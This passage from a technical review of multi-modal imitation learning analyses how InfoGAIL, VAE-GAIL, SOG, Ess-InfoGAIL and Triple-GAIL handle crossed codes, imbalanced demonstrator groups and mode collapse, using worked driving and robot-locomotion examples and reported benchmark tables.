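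A low loss shows only that the codes lead to different behaviour, not that the demonstrators differed in the same way, or at all. In one experiment with Reacher, Hausman and colleagues trained a policy with two codes on demonstrations that reached a single target in one consistent manner, and the policy learned two different paths to the target. They used only a subset of the demonstrated pairs, to make it easier for the codes to separate. The extra path is useful for a robot that needs a second way to do its job, but in a model of real people it would be a behaviour that the demonstrators never showed.

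### Crossed codes at the two junctions

The two junctions show that codes can be perfectly recognisable and still wrong. Half the demonstrators turn left at both junctions (LL) and half turn right at both (RR), so the correct solution uses one code for LL and the other for RR. If one code instead meant "left, then right" and the other "right, then left", the codes would be just as recognisable, but no demonstrator drives either route.

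Each of the four turns still makes up a quarter of the learner's driving, so the occupancy measure matches and the ideal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. The code can also be identified from any state-action pair, so the mutual information is at its maximum of log 2. For example, a left turn at the first junction always comes from the "left, then right" code, and so does a right turn at the second.

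| Policy | Routes | Ideal D | Mutual information | Runs on a demonstrated route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the code and tosses a coin | all four | ½ | 0 | 50% |
| True codes | LL and RR | ½ | 0.693 | 100% |
| Crossed codes | LR and RL | ½ | 0.693 | 0% |

The policy is deterministic under each code in both coded solutions, so the randomness term is also the same for both, and InfoGAIL's objective gives them exactly the same value. With λ₂ at zero, the crossed codes also score better than the coin-tossing policy, which at least follows a demonstrated route half the time. The code removes the randomness within each run, but the objective does not ensure that the resulting runs match the demonstrators'.

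Giving Q whole runs would not help, because LR and RL are as easy to tell apart as LL and RR. The comparison with the demonstrations lacks information about which choices belong to the same run. Once shuffled, the pairs from LL and RR drivers are identical to those from LR and RL drivers, so no method that uses only those pairs can recover the routes.

The number of equally good solutions grows with the number of junctions. One code can follow any sequence of turns as long as the other takes the opposite turn at every junction. With ten junctions, there are 512 ways to pair the routes, and only one is correct.

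Training also tends not to correct crossed codes once it has settled on them. If only the "left, then right" code changes its second turn, both codes turn left at the second junction. This worsens the match with the demonstrations and lowers the mutual information, so changing back increases the reward.

### What breaks the tie

*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves a theorem about a similar problem for programs that try to separate the hidden factors behind images. When there are several independent continuous factors, infinitely many scrambled versions of them produce the same data, so a method that receives only the data can't identify the right version without built-in assumptions about the model and the dataset. In an experiment with more than 12,000 trained models, the random starting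 point and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method.

The theorem is only an analogy here, because InfoGAIL's code in these experiments is a single discrete choice. Unlike Locatello's scrambled versions, which produce identical data, crossed codes produce routes that differ from the demonstrators'. These routes score the same as the demonstrators' because the discriminator compares single state-action pairs, so extra information can separate them.

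Sometimes the road itself provides that information. A car that passes on the right and then moves to the left has to cross over, and the discriminator can penalise this because no demonstrator made that movement at that point. This may be one reason InfoGAIL's codes came out correctly in the "pass" task. The penalty disappears if the demonstrators return to the middle lane between two lorries. At the second lorry, the state no longer shows how the car passed the first one, so the codes can switch sides.

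Giving the discriminator the previous turn also breaks the tie, because it can then detect the mixed routes. The policy no longer needs the previous turn as an input, because the code already serves as its memory. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the inputs included positions or actions from only the last few time steps, which would not be enough to connect two junctions half a minute apart.

The network's architecture can also favour one solution. If a code shifts the steering to the left at one junction, it may do the same at another junction that looks similar. This would favour LL and RR, which happen to be the routes the demonstrators took. If they had alternated between left and right, it would favour the wrong routes. Starting from behaviour cloning keeps the car close to demonstrated states, but it cannot link a code to a route because the recordings contain no codes.

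The most direct solution is to label the demonstrations. Kobayashi and colleagues give both the policy and the discriminator a task label. If every LL recording has label 1, the discriminator can give a right turn at the second junction a score of 0 whenever the label is 1, so crossed codes no longer match the data. However, this requires someone to know the labels, which InfoGAIL was meant to avoid.

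### Codes that change during a run

Sharma, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Directed-Info GAIL*, drop the assumption of one code per run. Their demonstrations contain several phases, such as picking up an object and then placing it somewhere else, and the code c_t can change at every step. Extending InfoGAIL's bound to a sequence of codes would require Q to infer the current code from the whole run, including the part that has not happened yet. They replace mutual information with directed information, which uses only the past:

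I(τ → c) = H(c) − Σ_t H(c_t | c_{1:t−1}, τ_{1:t})

Here τ_{1:t} is the part of the run up to the current state. The lower bound follows as before, with a network that predicts each code from the earlier codes and the run so far. The prior over code sequences is unknown, so a variational autoencoder first learns one from the demonstrations. Its encoder maps the current state and previous code to a new code, and its decoder predicts the demonstrated action from the state and the new code. The encoder stays fixed during adversarial training.

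On four standard control tasks, the method scored about as well as GAIL and also divided the movements into phases, such as jumping, being in mid-air and landing. In a pick-and-place task, neither method learned to grasp the object until Sharma and colleagues added a penalty for deviating from the demonstrated actions. With the penalty, the method's average return was −9.47, compared with −12.05 for GAIL (higher is better).

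One of their tests produced a tie much like the one at the junctions. Each demonstration traced a circle clockwise and then anticlockwise, so every position appeared with two opposite directions. Sharma and colleagues expected one code for each direction, but the autoencoder split the path into semicircles, which they call a valid solution. It can work if each code goes clockwise on one half of the circle and anticlockwise on the other, which is the crossed pattern again. Penalising each change of code produced the intended split.

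That penalty is based on the assumption that people rarely change what they are doing, and it suits phases that follow a set order. It would not solve the problem of the two groups of drivers. The encoder receives the current state and the previous code but not the previous action, so at the second junction it has no record of which way the driver turned at the first.

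## Walking styles: telling the discriminator which demonstration to compare with

Task labels prevent crossed codes because the discriminator can check each run against recordings with the same label. *Robust Imitation of Diverse Behaviors* (Wang, Merel and colleagues, 2017) gets a similar effect without labels. Its method turns each recording into a vector z, a short list of numbers, and gives the same z to the policy and the discriminator. The policy then has to imitate one recording at a time, and the discriminator compares the policy's run with that recording instead of the whole pool.

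### Turning a walk into a vector

The vectors come from a variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains two parts together: an encoder that compresses a recording into z, and a decoder that tries to reconstruct the recording from z. Wang and colleagues' encoder takes the whole sequence of states and outputs the centre and width of a bell curve, from which training draws z. The decoder has two networks. One is a policy that predicts each recorded action from the current state and z, and the other predicts the next state. For a recording τ, the VAE minimises

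−E_q[Σ_t (log π(a_t|s_t,z) + log p(s_{t+1}|s_t,z))] + KL(q(z|τ) ‖ p(z))

where q(z|τ) is the encoder's bell curve and p(z) is a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on the recording. The prediction term is small if z contains what the current state leaves out, such as whether this walker usually limps. The KL term is a charge for storing information in z. It pulls the bell curves of all recordings towards the same place, which encourages similar movements to have similar vectors. In a test with a simulated robot arm, Wang and colleagues blended the vectors of two reaching movements, and the arm reached for points between the two targets.

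The KL term can also erase the differences between demonstrators. Datres and colleagues analyse this for behaviour cloning with a similar autoencoder, whose KL term has an adjustable weight β. To reproduce K equally common modes without error, z must carry at least log K nats of information about the action, and the average KL term is at least as large as that information. A model that ignores z has a KL term of zero and some prediction loss L₀. If prediction losses can't be negative, the best solution has an average KL term of at most L₀/β, because otherwise ignoring z would give a lower total loss. With L₀ = 3, for example, the best solution can't perfectly separate two equally common modes, which requires 0.69 nats, if β is above 4.3.

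In their navigation tasks, success fell towards zero as β grew. They also note that the robot-learning method ACT uses β = 10 by default, which they expect to produce single-mode policies. Wang and colleagues' formula corresponds to β = 1, but whether that is low enough depends on L₀. If z ends up encoding nothing about the demonstration, their discriminator has no more information than GAIL's.

### One contest per demonstration

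After the VAE has finished training, its encoder stays fixed. One round of adversarial training then goes as follows.

1. Pick several recordings at random and draw a z for each from the encoder.
2. Run the policy once with each z, keeping z fixed during the run.
3. Update the policy with the reward −log(1 − D(s,a|z)), up to a maximum.
4. Update the discriminator to tell each run from the recording that supplied its z.

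The policy adds a learned correction to the action that the VAE's policy would take, so it starts from a rough imitation. The discriminator maximises

E_{τ∼demo} E_{z∼q(z|τ)} [(1/T) Σ_t log D(s_t,a_t|z) + E_{π(·|z)} log(1 − D(s,a|z))]

where T is the length of the recording. To explain what this achieves, Wang and colleagues analyse a simpler problem without time steps. Let y be one item of data and G(y|z) the probability that the learner produces it. If the encoder is exact, Bayes' rule gives p(y) q(z|y) = p(z) p(y|z). Picking an item and encoding it therefore produces the same combinations as picking z first and then an item that belongs to it. This allows the whole contest to be sorted by z:

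Σ_z p(z) [E_{p(y|z)} log D(y|z) + E_{G(y|z)} log(1 − D(y|z))]

Each bracket is the usual adversarial contest, restricted to one z. With an ideal discriminator it equals twice a Jensen-Shannon divergence minus log 4, so the total is

2 Σ_z p(z) JS(p(·|z), G(·|z)) − log 4

For a continuous z, the sum becomes an integral. GAIL makes a single comparison between two pools of data, whereas this objective averages a separate comparison for each z. If z indicates on which side a demonstrator passed an obstacle, each comparison uses only demonstrations from that side. In the three-action bandit, the policy that always picks action a would exactly match a recording of action a, so the policy that often hits the obstacle could never score better.

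In the two-junction example, the encoder receives the positions along the whole drive, so it can give LL recordings one vector and RR recordings another. The table compares the divergence that GAIL minimises with the average over z.

| Policy | Route for an LL vector | Route for an RR vector | GAIL's divergence | Average over z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True codes | LL | RR | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss at each junction | any | any | 0 | 0.216 |
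| Crossed codes | LR | RL | 0 | 0.347 |
| Always left | LL | LL | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Swapped codes | RR | LL | 0 | 0.693 |

Crossed codes now score lower than the true ones. A right turn at the second junction, paired with the vector of an all-left recording, appears nowhere in the demonstrations, so the ideal discriminator outputs 0 and the turn gets no reward. The collapsed policy also scores badly because it fails every comparison with an RR recording. Swapped codes get the worst possible score because the encoder has already determined which route each vector stands for. They would not be penalized in InfoGAIL, where codes have no meaning before training.

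Conditioning on z doesn't solve every memory problem, because the discriminator still receives single pairs from a recording. The visitor who always knocks three times produces identical recordings, so z adds no information, and the memoryless policy still matches the pairs perfectly.

### Tests on a walker and a humanoid

Wang and colleagues trained 60 policies for a simulated two-legged walker that moves in a plane, with target speeds of −1, 0, 1 and 3 metres per second. The reward constrained little else, so the policies developed varied and sometimes odd gaits. Each policy supplied 20 ten-second runs, for a total of 1,200 demonstrations.

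The VAE's policy imitated some of these runs but generally performed poorly, probably because the recordings covered too few states. To measure the effect of adversarial training, Wang and colleagues encoded 660 of the runs and compared each imitation's average speed with that of its recording. The adversarial stage brought the speeds much closer together, according to a chart in the paper.

They also trained plain GAIL with the same architecture and settings, and report that it "simply meshes different behaviors together" and is far less diverse. Meshing could mean switching or averaging, and low diversity suggests collapse. But much of the evidence is a video, and they don't count the gaits that GAIL kept. The speed test doesn't settle the question because it compares the full method with its own VAE stage, not with GAIL.

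The humanoid has 62 degrees of freedom. Its 250 demonstrations came from six controllers that imitated motion-capture styles, including a cat-like, a drunken and an elderly walk. The VAE's policy reproduced these styles reasonably well but was not stable enough for practical use. Adversarial training greatly reduced the share of runs that ended in a fall. Wang and colleagues also tested the method on five new controllers, three of which used styles from the training set.

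A low fall rate shows that the humanoid is stable, but it doesn't show that the policy has kept the different walking styles, since a policy that walked normally whatever z it received might never fall either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training makes it hard to measure the quality of the result.

### Later systems that compare motion by motion

Character animation researchers have adopted the conditional discriminator. ASE, a successor to AMP, used a mutual-information reward similar to InfoGAIL's. In *CALM*, Tessler, Kasten and colleagues (2023) argue that this reward is not enough on its own. ASE also needed a loss that made similar codes produce similar actions, and its characters still didn't reliably repeat a motion when given the same code.

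CALM encodes two-second clips as vectors and trains the encoder together with the policy. It minimizes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between each clip's transitions and those of a character given the clip's vector, averaged over all clips. This is the quantity in Wang and colleagues' lemma, applied to pairs of successive states. CALM switches clips at random moments during training, so the character learns to move from one motion to another.

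Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, use the same principle to train a humanoid that a user can direct with a motion, a target pose or a reward. They warn that a learner trained only to cover the same states as the whole dataset may end up with no policy that accurately reproduces the recordings. They compute the vector for a recording by averaging the learned representations B(s_i) of its states, z = (1/n) Σ_i B(s_i), so they don't need a separate encoder for whole recordings. But the average doesn't depend on order, so two recordings with the same states in a different order get the same vector.

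### Trying out codes until one fits

Vahabpour, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Imitation Learning via Self-Organizing Generative Models*, do without an encoder. (This is a different Wang.) Their method, SOG, finds a code for each recording by trial:

1. Take all K codes, or a random sample if the code is continuous.
2. For each candidate, let the policy predict the recorded actions, and calculate the average squared error over the recording.
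3. Keep the code with the smallest error and adjust the policy to reduce the error under that code.

The procedure resembles k-means clustering, which assigns each data point to the nearest centre and then moves the centres. Because each recording gets a single code, crossed codes such as LR fit the data badly. If left is −1 and right is +1, a code for LR gets one of the two turns wrong on every LL or RR recording, which gives an average squared error of 2, compared with 0 for the true codes.

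As in k-means, a poor start can still lead to a bad result. If one code initially fits both groups best, it gets all the recordings and converges to steering straight ahead, with an error of 1. The other code gets no recordings, so it never improves.

On its own, SOG is a form of behaviour cloning (SOG-BC). SOG-GAIL adds the SOG error, weighted by λ_S, to GAIL's policy loss. The discriminator doesn't receive the code, so the SOG term has to link each code to particular recordings. The discriminator provides feedback in states that the recordings don't cover.

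Vahabpour and colleagues compared both versions with InfoGAIL and with Wang and colleagues' method, which they call VAE-GAIL. In their locomotion tasks, a simulated robot moves in two or six directions, or at six speeds, and each mode has its own reward function. For each method, they matched codes to modes to maximize total reward. The table shows average rewards over 100 runs.

| Task | SOG-BC | SOG-GAIL | InfoGAIL | VAE-GAIL | Demonstrators |
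|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three circular paths | 992 | 986 | 766 | 912 | 998 |
| Ant, two directions | 1,165 | 1,101 | 221 | −385 | 1,069 |
| Ant, six directions | 1,073 | 1,023 | −15 | −573 | 1,032 |
| HalfCheetah, two directions | 222 | 1,533 | 484 | 84 | 1,686 |
| Humanoid, six directions | 5,996 | 5,458 | 1,334 | 2,286 | 6,207 |
| Walker, six speeds | 1,915 | 1,699 | 947 | 1,184 | 1,965 |
| Hopper, six speeds | 2,222 | 2,015 | 1,217 | 1,066 | 2,230 |

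SOG-GAIL came within about 15% of the demonstrators on all six locomotion tasks, while neither InfoGAIL nor VAE-GAIL came close on any of them. In another task, a robot arm had to reproduce recorded reaching movements. SOG-BC hit the target every time, SOG-GAIL 97% of the time, and VAE-GAIL only 18.6% of the time. InfoGAIL can't encode a recording, so it has no hit rate.

The gaps are large, but the comparison may be unfair to InfoGAIL. All three GAIL-based methods started from behaviour cloning. At this stage InfoGAIL received random codes, which trains a policy to ignore its code, while SOG-GAIL received the best-fitting code for each recording. VAE-GAIL's poor result on the arm is also hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' own arm test, in which the VAE's policy imitated new reaching movements well after training on 1,500 recordings. That test had no adversarial stage and used different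 data and a different implementation, so the cause is unclear.

SOG-BC scored higher than SOG-GAIL on every task except HalfCheetah, but the discriminator helped the ant make turns that were in none of the recordings. Vahabpour and colleagues forced these turns by changing the code in the middle of a run. With SOG-BC the ant often toppled over on sharp turns, while with SOG-GAIL it managed all six directions.

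SOG's codes don't always divide the data as a person would. *Self-Organizing Generative Models for Diverse Imitation Learning* (Vahabpour, 2022) describes a test on points that form two interlocking curves. A two-valued code separated the inner part of the figure from the outer part instead of separating the curves. Nothing in the loss favoured the intended split. If drivers differ in both speed and choice of lane, a two-valued code could capture either difference.

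InfoGAIL remains a baseline in later work such as *Diverse Policies Recovering via Pointwise Mutual Information Weighted Imitation Learning* (2024), but there seems to be no re-test from 2025 or 2026 that reports scores for both InfoGAIL and VAE-GAIL. Newer comparisons mostly concern behaviour cloning. *IMLE Policy* (2025) uses a principle close to SOG's, generating several candidate actions and training the one nearest to the recorded action. In Push-T, the block-turning task, demonstrators at the top of the T pushed left or right equally often from the middle, but mostly towards the closer side when near the edges. Judging by a plot of example paths, the IMLE policy kept even the rarer choice, while a diffusion policy favoured one side near the edges and a flow-matching policy averaged the two.

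### How to tell which modes survived

Vahabpour and colleagues use a separate reward function for each mode, so their rewards can be used to detect missing modes. With a single reward for the whole task, a missing mode can go unnoticed. For example, every policy below has the same average with the driving times from the two-junction example.

| Policy | Average drive | Runs on a demonstrated route | Demonstrated routes in use | Runs that match the encoded recording |
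|---|---|---|---|---|
| True codes | 15 min | 100% | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Coin toss at each junction | 15 min | 50% | 2 of 2 | 25% |
| Crossed codes | 15 min | 0% | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Always left | 15 min | 100% | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Swapped codes | 15 min | 100% | 2 of 2 | 0% |

*Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (2026) reports a similar case in which reinforcement learning fine-tuned a policy that could reach several equally rewarded goals. When the method allowed moderate changes to the policy, its paths became more direct and it still reached several goals, but when the method allowed larger changes, it reached only one. The reward didn't reflect this loss, because a policy that always reaches the same goal earns as much reward as one that varies among them.

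The discriminator's loss is no more reliable. With an ideal discriminator, GAIL's loss is log 4 − 2 JS, which equals 1.386 for the true, coin-tossing, crossed and swapped policies. The always-left policy would be detectable because its loss is 0.955, but dropping a smaller share of the modes barely changes the loss. If a learner drops one of ten equally common modes and divides its runs evenly among the rest, the ideal loss is 1.314. A poorly trained discriminator could easily hide that difference.

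A more direct method is to train a classifier on labelled demonstrations and use it to assign each of the learner's runs to a mode. The classifier needs a "none of these" category, or it will count averaged behaviour as one of the modes. Datres and colleagues' definition includes such a category for actions outside every valid set. The classifier must also be given whole runs, because the coin-tossing policy reproduces only the diversity in single turns. *Offline Learning of Controllable Diverse Behaviors* (2025) similarly distinguishes diversity in single transitions from diversity in whole trajectories.

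Coverage is the share of modes that the learner uses, and it depends on how often a mode must occur to count. Datres and colleagues set the threshold at 1% of runs. Success must be measured separately, because policies on their sixteen-route tasks found nearly all the routes but often failed. Reporting success for each mode shows whether the failures are concentrated in a few modes.

Agreement between codes and modes shows whether a user can choose a mode. InfoGAIL's codes have no fixed meaning, so an evaluator has to match them to modes after training, as Vahabpour and colleagues did. This inflates the score slightly because, with two codes and two modes, the better matching is right at least half the time even if the code has no effect. For continuous differences such as speed, mutual information doesn't require this matching. On a task with a range of running speeds, it was 1.58 nats for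 SOG-BC, 1.43 for SOG-GAIL, 0.75 for VAE-GAIL and 0.15 for InfoGAIL. The VAE-GAIL value uses the speed of the encoded recording in place of a code.

Most of these measures require knowing the modes in advance. The estimate that Datres and colleagues applied to the robot benchmarks does not, because it groups the action sequences that follow similar observations. It gave 15.9 to 16.0 modes in the tasks with sixteen routes. On the recordings of the tissue-grasping robot, it gave 1.5 modes for 10-step sequences and 2.3 for 30-step sequences, so the count depends on how many steps ahead the evaluator looks.

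## Groups of unequal size: what a wrong assumption about the mixture does

Li and colleagues set InfoGAIL's prior p(c) to give every code the same probability. That is right if every mode contributes equally to the demonstrations, but recordings of everyday behaviour are rarely so balanced. *BAGAIL* (2024), a method for uneven data, starts from the observation that most multi-modal imitation methods need roughly equal amounts of data for each mode and tend to collapse otherwise.

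Suppose 90% of the demonstrators pass the lorry on the left and 10% on the right, but the code has two equally likely values. Then no policy can both match the demonstrators and give each side its own code.

A proportional policy keeps the true shares. Under code 1 it always passes on the left, and under code 2 it passes on the left in 80% of runs and on the right in 20%. Overall, it passes on the right in 10% of runs, so the ideal discriminator outputs ½ everywhere. But the code has little effect on the driving. If H(x) is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability x, the mutual information between the code and the side is

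H(0.1) − ½H(0) − ½H(0.2) = 0.325 − 0.250 = 0.075 nats

A separated policy always passes on the left under code 1 and on the right under code 2, so the mutual information is at its maximum of 0.693 nats. But the car passes on the right in half its runs, five times as often as the demonstrators do, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.102.

### How strong the code reward has to be

With an ideal discriminator and an ideal Q, and without the randomness term, InfoGAIL minimises 2 JS − λ₁I, up to a constant. If the side is the only thing that reveals the code, the proportional policy scores −0.075λ₁ and the separated policy scores 0.204 − 0.693λ₁. The scores are equal at

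λ₁ = 0.204 / (0.693 − 0.075) = 0.33

Above this weight, the separated policy wins. Chen and colleagues' weight of 1 is three times the threshold.

A smaller weight reduces the distortion but doesn't remove it. The divergence is at its minimum at the true proportions, so a few extra right-hand passes barely increase it, while they already raise the mutual information. Any positive λ₁ therefore makes the minority too common. At λ₁ = 0.3, the best policy passes on the right in 17% of runs. The share reaches nearly 20% at about λ₁ = 0.35, and the optimum then jumps to full separation.

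Training can also get stuck at full separation with a much smaller weight λ₁. The discriminator's reward there is 1.03 for a left-hand pass and 0.18 for a right-hand pass, which should bring the car back to the left. But Q has learned to assign left-hand passes to code 1. If Q gives code 2 a probability of 1% after a left-hand pass, the reward for that pass under code 2 is 1.03 − 4.61λ₁, which is less than 0.18 for any λ₁ above 0.18.

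### When both codes go to the majority

Suppose half of the drivers who pass on the left stay close to the lorry and half swing wide. The demonstrations then contain 45% close left passes, 45% wide left passes and 10% right passes. A learner can use its two codes for close and wide left passes and never pass on the right.

| Policy | Passes on the right | Jensen-Shannon | Mutual information | Score at λ₁ = 1 (lower is better) |
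|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 10% | 0 | 0.075 | −0.075 |
| Separated | 50% | 0.102 | 0.693 | −0.490 |
| Close and wide, right dropped | 0% | 0.036 | 0.693 | −0.621 |
| Close under code 1, wide or right under code 2 | 10% | 0.001 | 0.693 | −0.690 |

At every λ₁, a policy that drops the minority scores better than one that separates it, because both have the same mutual information and dropping the minority distorts the shares less. When the codes are equally likely, the objective favours differences that split the data in half, whether or not those differences matter.

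The last row scores best of the four. The minority survives in it, but a user can't select the minority because code 2 mostly produces wide left passes. A learner that has stopped passing on the right may also never find this solution, since it would have to rediscover the manoeuvre by chance, like the robots that repeated half a gait.

Fu, Dong and colleagues (2025) report a similar split in a robot-dog experiment in *Learning Diverse Natural Behaviors for Enhancing the Agility of Quadrupedal Robots*. They trained InfoGAIL on recordings of real dogs, which walk far more than they jump. They report that it was prone to learning unwanted categories, for example by treating a slow trot and a fast trot as different behaviours. They don't say which gait, if any, disappeared as a result.

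Setting p(c) to 0.9 and 0.1 would let the modes separate without any mismatch. The mutual information would be 0.325 nats, the most that such an uneven code can carry. But this requires knowing the shares, and it doesn't determine which difference between drivers the code captures. If one driver in ten also indicates late, a code that separates drivers by late indicating scores just as well as one that separates them by passing on the right.

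### Learning the shares from a few labels

*Ess-InfoGAIL* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2023) adjusts the shares during training and uses a small number of labels to give the codes their meaning. It changes InfoGAIL in three ways.

The network Q also trains as an ordinary classifier on labelled demonstrations. The policy still gets more reward when Q correctly predicts its code, so behaviour under code 1 has to resemble the demonstrations with label 1. A second, continuous code has no labels and captures variation within a mode, such as stride length.

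The distribution p(c) becomes a set of adjustable probabilities p₁ to p_K. Drawing a category at random normally blocks the gradient, so Fu and colleagues use the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, following *Elastic-InfoGAN* (2019), which learned the code distribution for image generators:

c_i = exp((log p_i + g_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Here g_i is random noise, and a small τ makes one entry of c close to 1 and the others close to 0. c now changes smoothly with p_i, so training can adjust the shares. In the lorry example, the separated policy gets a higher reward for passing on the left, which raises p₁. The two rewards both equal 0.69 when p₁ reaches 0.9.

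The third change rewards Q for making confident predictions about the unlabelled demonstrations, provided that the average prediction matches p(c). Without that condition, Q could confidently put every demonstration in the same class.

The objective as written also contains the entropy H(c), which is highest when all codes are equally likely. If the update of p(c) included this term with a weight of 1, the lorry example would settle at 35% right-hand passes. The robot-dog paper treats H(c) as a constant, which avoids the problem.

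### Four simulated robots with uneven data

Fu and colleagues ran their main tests of Ess-InfoGAIL on four tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Reacher has six targets, and in Pusher, an arm pushes a cylinder to one of six positions. In both tasks, they removed the target from the state, so the policy can't tell from the state which one to aim for. In Walker-2D and Humanoid, the simulated body runs forwards, runs backwards or balances. They trained a separate policy for each mode and mixed trajectories from these policies in unequal amounts.

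They labelled 0.5% of the data for Reacher, 1% for Pusher and Walker-2D, and 2% for Humanoid. For Reacher, this was about ten short episodes per target, enough for Q to classify with nearly 92% accuracy.

The table gives the normalised mutual information between the code and the mode that a separately trained classifier recognises. It is 0 if the two are unrelated and 1 if they correspond perfectly. ACGAIL is an earlier method that trains on labels for all the data, while Elastic-InfoGAIL learns the shares without labels.

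| Method | Data labelled | Reacher | Pusher | Walker-2D | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | none | 0.153 | 0.376 | 0.439 | 0.388 |
| InfoGAIL | none | 0.301 | 0.604 | 0.657 | 0.550 |
| Elastic-InfoGAIL | none | 0.311 | 0.650 | 0.615 | 0.503 |
| ACGAIL | all | 0.537 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.544 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL without Gumbel-Softmax | 0.5–2% | 0.607 | 0.857 | 0.740 | 0.638 |
| Ess-InfoGAIL | 0.5–2% | 0.662 | 0.906 | 0.755 | 0.696 |

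Most of the improvement seems to come from the labels and better use of unlabelled data, rather than from learning the shares. Averaged over the four tasks, InfoGAIL scores 0.53 and Elastic-InfoGAIL 0.52, so learned shares alone didn't help. Ess-InfoGAIL reaches 0.71 without Gumbel-Softmax and 0.75 with it. Elastic-InfoGAIL also uses a different training signal, so its comparison with InfoGAIL doesn't fully isolate the effect of learning the shares.

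Surprisingly, ACGAIL does worse with all the labels than Ess-InfoGAIL does with a few. Fu and colleagues suggest that uneven data hinder ACGAIL's classifier, whereas their own labelled set contains equal amounts of every mode. To build such a balanced set, someone has to search the recordings for examples of the rare modes.

They also varied the imbalance in Reacher. When the most common mode had 20 times as much data as the rarest, Ess-InfoGAIL scored 0.704 and InfoGAIL 0.328. At a ratio of 200, which left the rarest mode with about two episodes, the scores were 0.625 and 0.291. With the ratio fixed at 100, increasing the number of modes from two to twelve lowered Ess-InfoGAIL's score from 0.711 to 0.613.

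These results show that the method works well with rare modes, but InfoGAIL was already weak at the lowest ratio tested. Without a test on equal groups, it is unclear how much of that weakness comes from the imbalance. The score does not measure how often each mode occurs, so the separated policy in the lorry example would get a perfect 1 even though it passes on the right five times too often.

### What the labels settle

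Unlabelled recordings can't show which distinction matters, "left or right" or "close or wide". Both distinctions describe the same pool of drives, so collecting more drives doesn't help. Labels can settle the question, but only if the two distinctions sort the labelled examples differently. If every labelled left-hand pass is close and every labelled right-hand pass is wide, Q can learn either distinction and still classify all the labelled examples correctly.

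The robot-dog controller relied on labels for less than 5% of about 20 minutes of motion capture. They defined five modes: walk, pace, trot, canter and jump. Instead of using Gumbel-Softmax, Fu, Dong and colleagues estimated the shares from Q's average prediction on the unlabelled recordings:

p_new(c) = β p_old(c) + (1 − β) · average of Q(c|s,s′)

where β controls how slowly the estimate changes. (Q actually receives a short window of observations.) The method matched codes to gaits better than GAIL, InfoGAIL and ACGAIL did. The resulting robot completed an obstacle course in more than 78% of attempts, but it used only the trot, canter and jump there, so the course didn't test whether it had kept the other two gaits.

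Estimating shares this way can exaggerate a minority. Suppose Q is right 92% of the time for each side in the lorry example. Out of every 100 drives, it correctly labels 9.2 as right-hand passes and mislabels 7.2 left-hand passes as right-hand, so the minority's estimated share is 16% instead of 10%.

Developers who have labels for all their data can avoid the shared comparison. *SkillX* (2026), which trains humanoid robots to play football, and *Push the Limit* (2026), which trains them to sprint and corner, both use one policy with a separate discriminator for each skill. Only the discriminator for the commanded skill provides the style reward. The policy's attempts at a rare skill are therefore compared only with recordings of that skill, and the designer sets how often each skill occurs by choosing the commands. *SkillX* also excludes stretches of motion that span a change of command,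 because they mix two skills.

If a robot needs every skill, it makes sense to train it on rare skills more often than they appear in the data. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* gives the example of a person whose demonstrations mostly show how to reach a goal and only briefly show how to avoid an obstacle. Weighting every state-action pair equally then puts too little emphasis on avoiding the obstacle. In a traffic simulation, though, the same correction would make rare types of driver too common.

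### Triple-GAIL: choosing the mode from the situation

Even the correct overall shares may not be enough, because people choose differently in different situations. A driver is more likely to change lanes behind a slow lorry than on an empty road, and a code drawn before the run, without regard to the traffic, can't reproduce that difference.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Triple-GAIL*, replace the fixed distribution with a selector C(c|s,a), a network that infers the appropriate mode from the current state and the previous action. A generator π(a|s,c) is the policy that carries out the chosen mode. The discriminator D(s,a,c) also receives the label, and it maximises

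E_demo[log D(s,a,c)] + ω E_π[log(1 − D(s,a,c))] + (1 − ω) E_C[log(1 − D(s,a,c))]

where ω, between 0 and 1, balances the generator's examples against the selector's. This comparison has a weakness, because the errors of the two networks can cancel. If a certain combination makes up 10% of the demonstrations, 5% of the generator's examples and 15% of the selector's, an equal mixture matches the demonstrations exactly.

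Fei and colleagues therefore also train the selector directly on the correct labels, for both the demonstrations (a loss called R_E) and the generator's runs (R_G). They prove that the full objective has a single optimum, at which both networks match the demonstrations. During training, each simulated run starts from a recorded episode and uses its label, so nobody has to guess p(c), but every recording needs a label.

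The driving test used 150 recorded 13-second trajectories from Interstate 80 in California. Hand-written rules labelled them as left lane changes, right lane changes or lane keeping. CGAIL, a simpler method that uses labels, used a separate classifier to choose modes, which stayed fixed after it was trained.

| Method | Runs without a collision | Average distance | Correct choice of mode |
|---|---|---|---|
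| Behaviour cloning | 6.8% | 82 m | – |
| GAIL | 73.9% | 168 m | – |
| CGAIL with a fixed classifier | 65.5% | 150 m | 83.2% |
| Triple-GAIL | 80.9% | 180 m | 90.7% |
| Recorded drivers | 100% | 210 m | – |

Triple-GAIL's positions on the road were also closest to the recorded ones for all three modes. CGAIL had labels too but collided more often than plain GAIL, so labels alone don't explain the result. Fei and colleagues suspect that CGAIL's fixed classifier chose badly because it wasn't trained together with the policy. Results from their own selector support this. Its accuracy fell to 81.3%, close to CGAIL's, without training on generated runs, and to 69.6% without the loss on demonstrations.

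Better selection can't close the whole gap to the demonstrators. In a strategy game, Triple-GAIL beat two built-in opponents in 73.9% and 68.3% of games. With the true labels instead of the selector's choices, it won 78.9% and 76.3%. The demonstrating programs won 95.2% and 90.6%.

Neither experiment shows how the method handles groups of unequal size on the road, because the driving data contained 50 trajectories of each kind. If lane changes make up less than two-thirds of ordinary driving, a selector trained on this sample will choose them too often when the situation is ambiguous.

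### How many modes are there?

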